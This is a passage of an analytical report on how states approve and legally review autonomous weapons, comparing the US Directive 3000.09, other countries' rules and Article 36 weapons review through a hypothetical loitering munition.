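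Ten answers are too few to generalise from. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and some were surveillance or planning tools, which need no senior review. But senior officials have to verify that a monitoring system exists before a weapon is fielded, and they will struggle to do so if the people building the weapon do not know whether one exists. By February 2026, the office that helps staff follow the guidelines had filled only three of the ten posts it had permission to fill.

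### The waiver for urgent military need

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Any of the four officials who conduct the reviews may ask for a waiver. The directive does not define urgency, and Human Rights Watch (2023) lists the waiver among the policy's "significant loopholes".

A waiver removes only the two senior approvals and the list of things that officials verify for them. The weapon still has to allow appropriate human judgment, pass realistic tests and undergo a legal review, because other parts of the directive require these. But the program no longer has to convince three people outside it that it has met those requirements. A program office in a hurry is the most likely to have skipped a test, and after a waiver other offices may not find out.

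The directive also sets no expiry date for waivers, whereas NSPM-11 limits its supplier waivers to a year. An army could field the example munition under a waiver to stop an armoured offensive and still be using it without review two years later. A Deputy Secretary could prevent this by writing an expiry date and a list of unfinished checks into each waiver. Congress must now be notified of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

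### What the directive does not cover

The directive does not cover mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, cyber capabilities or unarmed vehicles. Horowitz told DefenseScoop (2023) that several other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them to the directive.

Systems excluded from the directive avoid more of its requirements than systems exempt only from senior review. The Phalanx is exempt from senior review but must still meet the directive's standards for testing and human judgment. A mine with sensors that distinguish a tank from a lorry is excluded and would not have to meet those standards, though it selects and attacks its target without an operator. An unarmed drone that finds targets for other weapons is also excluded until somebody arms it.

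Early research is exempt from the review too. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not cover the science and technology phase, which includes laboratory work and field experiments. Breaking Defense reported that the most advanced American projects were in that phase at the time, including the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a drone meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. Engineers can therefore build and fly an autonomous weapon before any of the senior officials has considered it. The exemption does not extend to using the weapon in war, because the directive counts even a prototype as fielded once the armed forces put it into operational use. An "experiment" that used live warheads against real enemies in a combat zone would be a sign that someone is avoiding the review.

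The directive does not ban any type of weapon, even those that target people. Such weapons do not qualify for the exemptions for autonomous weapons, so they need approval from senior officials, who may grant it. The closest thing to a prohibition is the requirement that engagements stay within a set time and area. Scharre interprets this to mean that the Pentagon cannot field a weapon with no limits on either.

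Pentagon officials sometimes describe a stricter policy than the one they have. In June 2026, one told NOTUS for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". Horowitz writes that the drafters deliberately left "in the loop" out of the directive. A commander who took the official's statement as the rule would wrongly think American policy prohibits the example munition, which only needs the right approvals.

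### How often the Pentagon has used the review

No weapon is publicly known to have completed the senior review. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo" it. According to Human Rights Watch, the Congressional Research Service also found that year that no weapon was known to have gone through it. By January 2023 the Pentagon was telling campaigners it could not comment on specific weapons. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found the department still "largely unforthcoming" in June 2026 about how it applies the directive.

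Breaking Defense gave two possible explanations for the 2019 statement, either that nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review or that every such weapon had received a waiver. Horowitz's account supports the first, because many people inside the Pentagon believed that the policy prohibited autonomous weapons, and a program manager who believed that was unlikely to propose one. Scharre told Breaking Defense that the old directive did not explain whom to approach or how to start a review. Programs could also have stayed in the research phase or kept their weapons semi-autonomous.

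The 2023 revision removed some of these obstacles by adding the flow chart, the working group and an address for requests. Confusion would now be a less likely explanation if there had still been no reviews, but the Pentagon no longer publishes the number of reviews.

According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons or is developing them. The directive permits offensive, fully autonomous weapons after review but does not list any that officials have approved. It therefore cannot support Just Security's argument that, on a natural reading of the directive, the American military does not currently authorise any such weapon.

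### The update that NSPM-11 ordered

NSPM-11 required the updated directive by 3 September 2026, 90 days after President Trump signed the memorandum. The White House also ordered yearly reviews of the directive to keep up with changes in AI. Previously, the Pentagon had to reissue, update or cancel it only once a decade.

The deadline passed without a published text. Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, a South Korean newspaper report that draws on the Washington Post, noted in late September that the new directive was still not public, and none had appeared by early December. Hegseth may have missed the deadline or may have issued an update without releasing it. The second is plausible because the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets in April without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story,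 revealed the change in June. The revised doctrine says that faster warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". A program office should ask the Under Secretary for Policy which text applies before relying on the 2023 version.

The memorandum gives only a general idea of what an update might change. It requires agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could mean fewer reviews or wider exemptions. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, and defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can monitor or correct the example munition during its half hour in the air. Drafters who read the definition strictly could require a radio link, while more lenient drafters could let the army meet it by inspecting the wrecks and correcting the software before the next launch.

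Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a former Marine, objected to the speed of the rewrite. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked whether anyone had properly analysed how changes might endanger American troops. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on friendly forces and on civilians in countries that host American bases. After such an incident, the United States could lose the use of a base or of an ally's airspace. An enemy would then have a reason to cause one by deceiving a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly.

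Gallego put six questions to Hegseth and asked for answers by 26 June. One was whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon body buying drones in large numbers, has staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. Gallego told NOTUS the following week that he had received no reply.

Gallego's point about deliberate deception deserves the most attention because it applies even to a weapon that works as its makers intended. If an enemy parks decoy tanks beside an allied barracks, the example munition may dive at them. The complaint about the 90 days is weaker. Horowitz called the 2023 changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", and officials could draft a similar revision in three months. Whether 90 days is too short depends on what Hegseth changes, which nobody outside the government can yet check. Horowitz told NOTUS that an update did not worry him much because the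 military wants weapons that work, but that it would be useful for Congress to write the human role in decisions about using force into law.

### The dispute over definitions

The order to update the directive has also reopened an argument about what counts as an autonomous weapon. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and Mande argue that officials look for autonomy in drones and missiles, although it increasingly lies in the software that commands them. Such software combines reports from many sensors, assigns targets and selects the weapon for each strike. Ukraine's Delta system already does some of this for a force that uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Bondar and Mande want the directive to cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is in a munition or on a server.

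Just Security proposes keeping the existing definitions but clarifying them. It asks the Pentagon to explain how narrowly an operator must define a specific target group, and how the definitions apply to software that plans and carries out several steps of an attack. Both proposals are meant to deal with command software, but they differ on whether the software should itself count as a weapon.

The directive's present wording covers more than Bondar and Mande acknowledge. It defines an operator as a person. If a program on a server picks a tank and sends a munition to destroy it, no operator has selected the target, so the munition cannot be semi-autonomous. The army therefore could not avoid review by moving the choice of target from the munition to the server. However, officials would be reviewing the munition and might not look closely at a program that also directs twenty other weapons,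 which is a good reason to name the software in the directive.

A broad definition could delay approvals, though. Bondar and Mande would include any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which might cover route planners and programs that sort intelligence reports. The same few officials would have to review them all, through a procedure that no weapon is publicly known to have completed. A long queue for approval would also slow the adoption of autonomy, which Bondar and Mande want the United States to speed up.

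Neither proposal deals with software that recommends targets to a person who approves them very quickly. Segye Ilbo, again citing the Washington Post, reports that American forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Working without a break, one officer checking all of them would have had less than a minute and a half per target, and ten officers sharing the work would have had about 14 minutes. A missile fired at any of those targets is semi-autonomous in both cases, because a person selected the target and the directive sets no minimum review time.

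## Approval rules in other countries

Few governments outside the United States have published an approval procedure as specific as the Pentagon's, which has a flow chart and named officials. Four questions help to compare countries' rules: who must approve an autonomous weapon, what the state rules out, how much of the rule is public, and what happens if someone breaks it. The United Kingdom has published fairly full answers, while Israel has published hardly any. Ukraine has had to work out its answers during a war, and most of them are found in how it buys drones.

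### The United Kingdom

Britain's Ministry of Defence bases approval of AI systems on their risk. Its *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, sets the same approval rules for everything from personnel software to missiles. A project team rates the ethical risk of its system by likelihood and impact, and the rating determines who approves it. The ministry's Second Permanent Secretary, a top civil servant, or in exceptional cases a minister, approves systems with the two highest ratings, critical and severe. A department-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments, handles major risks. The service or command running the project handles moderate and minor risks, and may delegate them further down.

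The weak point is that teams must rate the risk that remains when every safeguard is in place and working as intended. Without safeguards, the example munition might destroy a bus, which most people would call a severe risk. But if the team believes that the classifier rejects buses and that satellite positioning keeps the munition inside its square, it may rate the risk "moderate". The army could then approve the munition without review by the senior officials who might have doubted the classifier. An auditor should therefore ask for the rating before safeguards as well as after, and for the test results that justify the difference.

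The ministry gives "special attention" to AI in "kinetic effects", which means physical attack, and refers such projects to its Defence AI and Autonomy Unit. The wording could mean that every AI weapon goes to the unit, or only those whose rating already requires top-level approval. Projects may also depart from a requirement they cannot meet, provided they assess and manage the extra risk.

JSP 936 bans no type of weapon. According to the ministry's cover note, compliance depends on how a system does something rather than on what it does. JSP 936 requires "meaningful human control", the phrase campaigners use, but people exercise this control through "context-appropriate human involvement", and the ministry judges what involvement is appropriate. *New UK government position on autonomous weapons*, by Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty article on legal review, objected that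 this could mean "almost anything".

Britain also told the United Nations in 2024 that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. It defined them as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. The promise is nearly circular, since Britain rules out only weapons that lack the involvement it thinks appropriate. If the ministry decided that a commander's choice of square, half hour and target class was enough involvement, it could buy the example munition and keep the promise.

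The rule on breaches is firmer and requires users to withdraw a system in service if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, until officials at the right level have reviewed it. Each major part of the ministry and armed forces must also send the Second Permanent Secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, with evidence that auditors can check. The public can read these rules and see who approves a severe risk, but can't read the toolkit that teams use to decide whether a risk is severe. The toolkit is the second part of JSP 936, which *Supporting Resources*, a web page made with the government's defence laboratory for project teams, describes as unavailable to the general public.

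In May 2026 British ministers were re-examining whether people should always choose targets, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. Al Carns, then the armed forces minister, said there must be a human in the loop, but that forces must be able to "take the human out of the loop when required". He said this was consistent with existing policy, and that some British missiles already fly ahead, identify targets and strike them. Jessica Dorsey, a specialist in international law at Utrecht University, told the newspaper that no British commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions, though doing so could strain the law on responsibility and civilian protection.

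Britain has kept the wording through a change of prime minister. According to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*, Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, told Parliament that Britain would keep human involvement in weapons that detect, select and engage targets. The procedure around that wording has loosened more visibly. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* describes a £100 million taskforce for rapid AI development, to which ministers gave "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls". Drone Wars UK campaigns against armed drones, but the exemptions are significant if the quotation is accurate. A review of any weapon from this taskforce would first need to establish whether the exemptions covered JSP 936.

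### Australia and France

Australia's 2019 paper for the Geneva talks, titled "system of control", describes the steps through which the armed forces already control any weapon: design, testing, legal review, training, rules of engagement, targeting procedures and evaluation after an attack. It proposes no separate approval for autonomy. Australia's approach relies on these steps together providing enough control, even if none would be enough alone.

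That holds only if the checks are independent. Suppose each of four checks has an even chance of catching a fault in the example munition's classifier. If the four groups work from different evidence, the fault gets past all of them one time in 16. If they all rely on the same test report, it may get past them half the time. An official who counts the steps without asking what evidence each relied on will overestimate how much control they provide.

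Australia's defence department issued a new AI policy in March 2026. It requires AI to be lawful, to follow principles based on Australian values and to have controls in proportion to the risk. In an article for The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, an officer argues that the policy does not specify what standard a commander must meet. In the article's hypothetical scenario, an Australian commander has 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by an ally's AI and asks the legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" The article argues that, in practice, Australians working with allies apply whichever standard the ally has built into the tool. If so, approval rules for such equipment are largely set in Washington or London.

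France rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons but permits partly autonomous ones within limits. Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, said in 2019 that France would not entrust decisions of life and death to a machine beyond all human control. In 2021 the ministry's ethics committee defined the two categories. A fully autonomous lethal weapon can change its own rules of operation, including those for attacking targets, and act without any assessment by the military command. A partly autonomous one may be allowed to identify, classify and even engage targets, within limits of time, area and mission set by the command.

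Many weapons that France classes as "partly autonomous" are autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. The example munition would probably be one of them, because its software cannot change the commander's limits in flight. France and the United States can therefore take opposite positions on "fully autonomous" weapons and still field the same munition. The committee only advises the minister, and France has not published an approval chart or a specific consequence for crossing the line into full autonomy.

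### China, Russia and Israel

In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, China gave a narrow description of the weapons it considers unacceptable. Such a weapon is lethal, works without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon that killed regardless of its target would already be unlawful, and few generals would want to use one near their own troops.

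The example munition has the first three features but not the last two, since it looks only for armoured vehicles and does not learn in flight. If a weapon needs all five to be unacceptable, the munition falls into neither of China's categories, because people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time and they cannot do so with this one. The paper does not specify what a state should do with such a weapon. China has published nothing on who in its armed forces would decide, or what would happen to an officer who ignored the distinction.

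Russia's definition leaves out more. In a 2019 paper for the same talks, it defined a lethal autonomous weapon as a fully autonomous uncrewed device "other than ordnance" that carries out missions without an operator. A loitering munition is arguably ordnance, so the definition may not cover the example munition or the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition. The Financial Times reports that Russia is thought to use Lancets to strike Ukrainian targets autonomously, though how far people are involved is unclear. Russia accepts in its papers that people must keep control of such weapons, but it argues that each state should choose its own form of control, and it names no approving official.

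Israel has published no approval policy for autonomous weapons, although it has made and exported the Harpy for decades. Its most detailed official account of AI in targeting came in response to criticism. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine*, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that the military relied heavily in Gaza on an AI system called Lavender, and that officers approved its recommendations after about 20 seconds. According to The Cove, the military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, intended "to aid human analysis, not to replace it". Even if the 20-second figure is correct, outsiders cannot tell whether approving a recommendation that quickly broke a rule, because they do not know what the rules require.

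### How Ukraine certifies and buys drones

A maker that wants to sell a drone to the Ukrainian state first has it codified. The maker submits technical documents and test results, and the Ministry of Defence enters the drone in the military catalogue under a stock number and admits it to service. The government simplified the procedure in 2023 so that small firms could get new designs to the front sooner.

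Codification confirms to a buyer that the drone exists in a settled version and broadly performs as its maker claims, but it is a weaker check on autonomy. The Pentagon asks whether an operator selects the target. Public accounts of codification mention no such question and no maximum rate of misidentification. When the ministry announced in September 2023 that it had admitted the Saker Scout to service, it stressed that the drone could recognise camouflaged vehicles and report their position. The Financial Times now describes it as an autonomous drone that locates and strikes targets. A recognition error that wastes a minute of an analyst's time during scouting can kill someone when the same software is used to attack, so the change of use deserved a second approval. Ukraine has not said whether it gave one.

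The state's Defence Procurement Agency makes some purchases, and brigades also buy for themselves. Since 2025 units have been able to choose drones in online marketplaces. In one, DOT-Chain Defence, the brigade places the order and the agency pays. In another, run by the government's technology cluster Brave1, units spend points they earn by submitting videos of confirmed hits. Units soon stop buying a drone that keeps missing, which is a faster and perhaps more reliable test than many official trials.

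But this market tests only whether munitions hit enemy targets, not what else they hit. Suppose a brigade launches 1,000 munitions, of which 700 hit Russian vehicles, 290 hit nothing and 10 hit civilian cars. The brigade sees a success rate of 70 per cent and orders more. Brigades earn no points for videos of hits on civilian cars, so those ten may leave no trace in the data that guides the next purchase. To find them, the ministry would have to collect footage of every attack, including the failures.

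### What the drones do by themselves, and who decides

Ukraine uses semi-autonomous drones that take over from the pilot for the final approach, as well as more autonomous ones. The Saker Scout, one of the more autonomous drones, uses computer vision to find and strike 47 preset categories of military equipment as well as infantry, according to the Financial Times. Pilots normally fly a third, intermediate type, which can choose a target when the link fails. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to do this when Russian jamming cuts off human control.

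The Russian and Ukrainian armies both use Soviet-designed tanks, so a drone whose classifier recognises a T-72 perfectly may still attack a Ukrainian one. A Ukrainian commander therefore has to send the drone to an area where only Russian tanks should be. Infantry is an even harder category, because the law protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and a small camera may not show which soldiers these are.

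Ukraine has published no rule on who may let a drone choose its own target. The decision probably falls to the commander of the unit that flies it. The maker also has a part in it, by deciding which modes the drone has and what it does when it loses signal. If the drone automatically starts selecting targets at that point, the crew may authorise an autonomous attack merely by launching it into jamming. The ministry could keep the decision with commanders by requiring makers to deliver drones with target selection locked, and giving the key to an officer of a stated rank.

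Hundreds of private firms make drones for Ukraine. Charities also buy drones with donations, volunteers assemble small ones at home, and workshops near the front alter hardware and software. A donated drone can reach a unit without a state contract, so it skips the ministry's document check and the ministry may have no file on it. These direct links between makers and crews also let Ukraine correct faults quickly. An engineer may have a fix within days of hearing about a fault from a crew.

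Ukraine could check these drones without slowing deliveries much, because it has combat footage that other governments lack. The ministry could set aside a few thousand clips that no maker has seen, including clips of farm machinery, ambulances and surrendering soldiers, and test every new classifier on them before admitting it to service. The computing might take an afternoon. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) report in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that Britain signed an agreement in August 2026 for access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, to train its own military systems on battlefield data. British officials would also need test clips from elsewhere, since software trained on Ukrainian fields may do worse in a city or a desert.

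### Differences in wording and in substance

| State | Who approves | What it rules out | What is public | If someone breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Officials at a level set by the risk rating | Weapons without "context-appropriate human involvement" | The main rule, but not the risk toolkit | Users must withdraw a system that behaves unacceptably |
| Australia | The usual authorities for any weapon | Weapons that nobody could use lawfully | The 2019 paper and the 2026 policy | No separate public rule |
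| France | No public procedure specific to autonomy | Lethal weapons that escape the command's limits | The ethics committee's opinion | No separate public rule |
| China | No public answer | Weapons with the five features | Papers for diplomats | No public answer |
| Russia | No public answer | No type of munition | Papers for diplomats | No public answer |
| Israel | No public answer | No type, beyond what the law forbids | Statements and replies to critics | No public answer |
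| Ukraine | The ministry admits the drone, and units choose it | No public limit specific to autonomy | Much of the purchasing procedure | No separate public rule |

The states differ mainly in the second and last columns. The differences in the third column matter less, because Britain, France and China each reject a kind of weapon that hardly anyone would want to buy, and none of the seven states clearly rules out the example munition. If a British official approves a weapon at the wrong level, an auditor could prove that the official broke a written rule. An outside auditor examining an approval in China or Israel would have no text to check it against.

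### What pressure from an enemy does to limits

Jamming gives armies the most direct reason to loosen a limit on autonomy. A drone that loses its link can crash, fly home or carry on alone, and it has a chance of hitting a target only if it carries on. Suppose an army's manual requires a pilot to choose every target unless the link fails, and jamming breaks the link on 60 of 100 flights. The rule would remain in the manual but would not apply to most flights. The Pentagon would classify such a drone as autonomous because it considers all of a weapon's intended modes, but a government that considers only the normal mode would not.

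Jamming can also cause a weapon to search outside its approved area. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia, a NATO member. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military had discussed another theory, that the drones locked on to the wrong facility by themselves, possibly after jamming had disrupted them. If false signals shifted the example munition's search area three kilometres to the east, 30 of its 100 square kilometres would lie outside the area its commander had approved. A shift of ten kilometres would put all of it outside.

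The argument for loosening limits is that opponents will not observe them. Carns said that adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop", and Cole and Wilkinson describe an example from July 2026, when a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians. It was reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of a weapon killing civilians with no human involvement. An army that has to wait for a pilot's signal may well lose to one that does not. But a classifier does not become more accurate because the enemy ignores limits, and the people near the wrong target may be the army's own troops or, as in Latvia, its allies. The argument is a much stronger reason to build drones that can finish an attack without a link than to send them where nobody has tested them.

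The British government began reviewing its rules for uncrewed and autonomous systems in February 2026. It could use the review to define the exception that Carns described, since the phrase "when required" does not specify who decides. A usable rule would specify which rank may switch a weapon to choosing its own targets, where and for how many hours the permission applies, and in which log the weapon records the switch.

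## Legal review of a new weapon

Before an army fields the example munition, a lawyer has to work out whether anyone could use it without breaking international law. The lawyer reviews only its legality, while the officials who approve weapons decide whether their forces should have it. A legal reviewer may therefore have to reject an effective weapon or pass an ineffective one.

### The duty and the states it binds

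Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, adopted in 1977, requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would break international law "in some or all circumstances". A method is a way of using weapons, such as bombing from high altitude. The reviewer must consider all international law that binds the state, which can include human rights treaties as well as humanitarian law.

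The duty to review a weapon begins as soon as a state starts to study it. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006), written for the ICRC, recommends one review at the design stage, more as engineers build and test prototypes, and in any case one before the state signs a production contract. A state that buys a finished weapon must also review it, and cannot rely on the opinion of the seller or another government.

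More than 170 states are party to the protocol. The United States and Israel are not, although both review their new weapons. Lawyers disagree about whether non-parties must also review their weapons under customary law, which arises from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) shows that there is little evidence for a full customary duty. Many parties probably carry out no reviews. The United States has said that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law" and reviews weapons as a matter of policy. Israel recommends reviews without calling them obligatory.

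A better argument supports a narrower duty. The 1949 Geneva Conventions, which also bind the United States and Israel, require states to respect humanitarian law and ensure respect for it. The ICRC derives a duty to review weapons from this, and Buchan agrees, because a state can hardly ensure that its forces obey the law if it doesn't check whether they can use their weapons lawfully. But this duty would require a review only before fielding, and only of compliance with humanitarian law. A state outside the protocol could therefore lawfully develop the example munition for years without a review, as long as it carried one out before fielding the weapon.

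In Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense requires a legal review of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon it intends to buy or modify, including those exempt from senior review, such as the Phalanx gun. The lawyers must consider both domestic and international law.

The American rules, however, cover weapons and weapon systems but not other "means" of warfare, the lawyers' term for equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly adds to a force's ability to attack. Buchan puts Israel's Lavender system in this category because it helps officers choose whom to attack. A party to the protocol would have to review such software, but the United States would have to only if its lawyers considered it an integral part of a weapon. The chatbot that reportedly helped American forces find targets in Iran may therefore not have needed a weapons review.

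### What the reviewer needs to see

Lawand and colleagues say a program office should submit a file describing the weapon, its intended targets and how it injures or destroys. The file should also say how accurate and reliable the targeting mechanism is, how large an area the weapon affects, and whether the force can limit those effects in time and space. Doctors and environmental scientists may have to contribute if the weapon causes unfamiliar injuries or lasting damage to the land. The reviewer also needs the draft manual and tactics, since whether a weapon is lawful can depend on how a force uses it.

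The part of the file about targeting can be short for an artillery shell, because a crew aims it, but it should be the longest part for the example munition. The reviewer needs to know which objects the classifier misidentifies as armoured vehicles, in what terrain and weather evaluators tested it, and what the munition does if it loses its satellite signal or reaches the end of its half hour without finding a target.

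Program offices often leave out something a reviewer needs. Lawand and colleagues therefore recommend that reviewers have the power to order further tests. US Army reviewers had this power when their guide appeared, because a regulation required the developer to carry out any experiments the Army's senior lawyer requested. If every performance figure in a review file comes from the manufacturer, the reviewer probably lacked this power or did not use it.

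### The tests, applied to the example munition

A reviewer first checks whether any rule bans or restricts that kind of weapon. Treaties prohibit poison, chemical and biological weapons, blinding lasers, and weapons that injure mainly with fragments that X-rays cannot detect. Most states have also given up anti-personnel mines. The example munition carries an ordinary explosive warhead with steel fragments, so none of these bans applies. But a version that landed after half an hour and waited for a tank to drive past would probably count as a mine, and the reviewer would have to apply the separate rules on mines.

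If no specific ban applies, the reviewer checks the weapon against the general rules for all weapons. One prohibits weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, meaning injuries to soldiers beyond what any military purpose requires. An anti-tank warhead causes terrible wounds, but military doctors already treat wounds of that kind, and destroying a tank has a clear military purpose. Another rule prohibits weapons that a state expects to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. A munition that burns one vehicle and the grass around it does far less damage than that.

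The munition could break the rule against weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. A weapon breaks this rule if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective, or if nobody can limit its effects as the law requires. The crew directs the munition only at a square of land, and the classifier selects the target within it. The reviewer therefore has to decide whether the classifier is accurate enough for the attack to count as directed at armoured vehicles. No treaty sets a permitted error rate. A munition that was as likely to attack a harvester as a tank would clearly fail, and one that made a single such mistake in 10,000 attacks would probably pass, but a reviewer has little legal guidance for anything in between.

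Lawand and colleagues add a final check against the "Martens clause", a provision from 1899 that protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case. They think a reviewer should reject a weapon that violates these principles. Buchan considers the clause an aid to interpreting other rules, and the United States told a meeting in Geneva in 2015 that the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon. The disagreement hardly matters for a munition that targets tanks, but it could decide the review of a weapon that selects people as targets, because some opponents would consider such a weapon inhumane even if it never made a mistake.

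### What counts as normal use

A reviewer only has to judge a weapon in its "normal or expected use". Almost any weapon can be used unlawfully, so a reviewer who had to consider every misuse could approve almost nothing. If a commander launches the example munition over a crowded market, that is misuse, and it does not necessarily mean the review was wrong.

The conditions an army should expect are harder to define. If the army plans to defend a farming region, normal use includes launching the weapon over wheat fields in August, when harvesters are working there. The review should also cover jamming and decoys, which the army does not choose but knows an enemy will try.

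A program office can weaken a review by describing the normal use too narrowly. If it writes "open desert", the lawyer can approve the munition based on desert tests, and the army can issue it the following year to a brigade stationed among farms. This can happen without anyone lying and with a review still on file, but an auditor can detect it by comparing the use the reviewer assumed with the training manual and with the places where units keep the munition.

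### Conclusions and conditions

A reviewer may find a weapon lawful, find it unlawful in all circumstances, ask the engineers to change it, or approve it with conditions. Australia's 2024 guide, which Buchan quotes, has standard wording for conditional approval: use of the weapon is "generally lawful, but with the following employment considerations". Buchan gives the example of an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much worse in other conditions. The reviewer can turn those findings into a checklist for commanders.

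Suppose tests of the example munition found that it works well over desert and open grassland, sometimes takes a harvester for a tank, and cannot tell an armoured ambulance from a troop carrier. A careful reviewer might approve it on these conditions:

1. Crews launch it only over desert or open grassland, and never over farmland until the maker has retrained the classifier and evaluators have tested it again.
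2. The search area contains no town or village, and no road open to civilian traffic.
3. Scouts or drones have observed the whole area within the hour before launch and have found no civilians, farm machinery or friendly armour.
4. Nobody launches it where armoured ambulances are working or where enemy crews have begun to surrender.
5. The munition disarms itself and comes down inside the search area if the half hour ends or it loses track of its position.
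6. The commander who orders the launch has read the test results, including the list of objects that the classifier confuses with tanks.
7. The approval covers one warhead and one version of the software, and the program office must bring any change to either back to the reviewer.

Engineers can build the self-disarming function into the munition and program it to reject a search area that overlaps a town on its stored map. But the conditions on scouting and ambulances depend on people following them. A reviewer should ask for a design change wherever one would work, because a tired crew can overlook an instruction in a manual.

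Conditions set by the legal review have no effect unless someone copies them into the rules of engagement or the operating procedures. An inspector can check this in an afternoon by comparing the review with the launch instructions. If the review excludes farmland and the instructions do not mention it, the control has failed, even if the weapon has not yet hit any farm machinery.

Some forces will not be able to meet the conditions. An army with no scouts or drones to spare, for example, cannot observe 100 square kilometres before each launch. The reviewer should then refuse approval, because the finding that the munition is lawful depended on that observation.

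### When the software does part of the judging

The method of legal review was developed when weapons did not choose targets. Commanders normally judge distinction, proportionality and precautions for each attack, using the facts available at the time. The reviewer of a rifle does not have to assess whether it can tell a soldier from a farmer, because the person firing it has to do that. In the example munition, software handles part of this judgment, so the reviewer has to assess months in advance what the software will do.

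Distinction is the easiest of the three to test, since evaluators can show the classifier thousands of vehicles and count its mistakes. The software does not assess proportionality. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and the munition estimates neither, so it would dive at a burnt-out tank even if a full bus were beside it.

A reviewer can deal with part of this problem by limiting where crews may launch. Suppose the warhead kills people within 20 metres, a circle of about 1,250 square metres. In countryside with 20 inhabitants per square kilometre, that circle contains an average of one person in every 40 strikes. In a town with 2,000 per square kilometre, it contains an average of two or three people per strike. Actual numbers vary widely because people gather at places such as farmhouses and bus stops. The averages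 still give a reviewer good grounds to exclude towns, where a commander would have to know which tanks were worth the likely deaths, and the munition cannot distinguish those tanks from others.

The duty to take precautions raises a different difficulty because it obliges those in charge of an attack to cancel it if they learn that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Nobody can cancel an attack by the example munition after launch. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether careful scouting beforehand makes up for this.

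Reviewers also have to know how software fails. Buchan warns that because nobody can read a classifier's weights as rules, a good test record may be "more luck than judgement". An enemy may also disguise a school bus so that the software mistakes it for a military lorry. Lundgren and Wood argue that if a weapon keeps learning in service, evaluators can hardly test it in the way that fielding requires.

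Buchan would require technical experts to satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer should restrict the system to defence or to stable surroundings, require direct human control, or reject it. Few current image classifiers would count as explainable in a strict sense, so a reviewer who applied this standard literally would heavily restrict most autonomous weapons. A reviewer who accepted good test results in place of an explanation would have to be sure that the test conditions resembled those of the war.

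The lawyer needs to know what to ask, but does not need to be an engineer. If a file gives a classifier's accuracy as 98 per cent, the lawyer should ask what was in the test set. A classifier that labels everything a tank would be 98 per cent accurate on a test set of 980 tanks and 20 harvesters.

### How many states carry out reviews

As of July 2019, fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons, according to The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict*. If that count includes the United States and Israel, which are not parties to the protocol, at most 17 of its more than 170 parties were known to meet their obligation, or about one in ten. The true number may be higher, since a state can review weapons without telling anyone. Many of the remaining parties buy weapons rather than make them, but Article 36 also applies to purchases.

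Even fewer governments have explained how they review new weapons. By 2006, six had given the ICRC the documents that set up their procedures. A collection by SIPRI (2017), a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes the procedures of nine countries, based on their own answers to a questionnaire.

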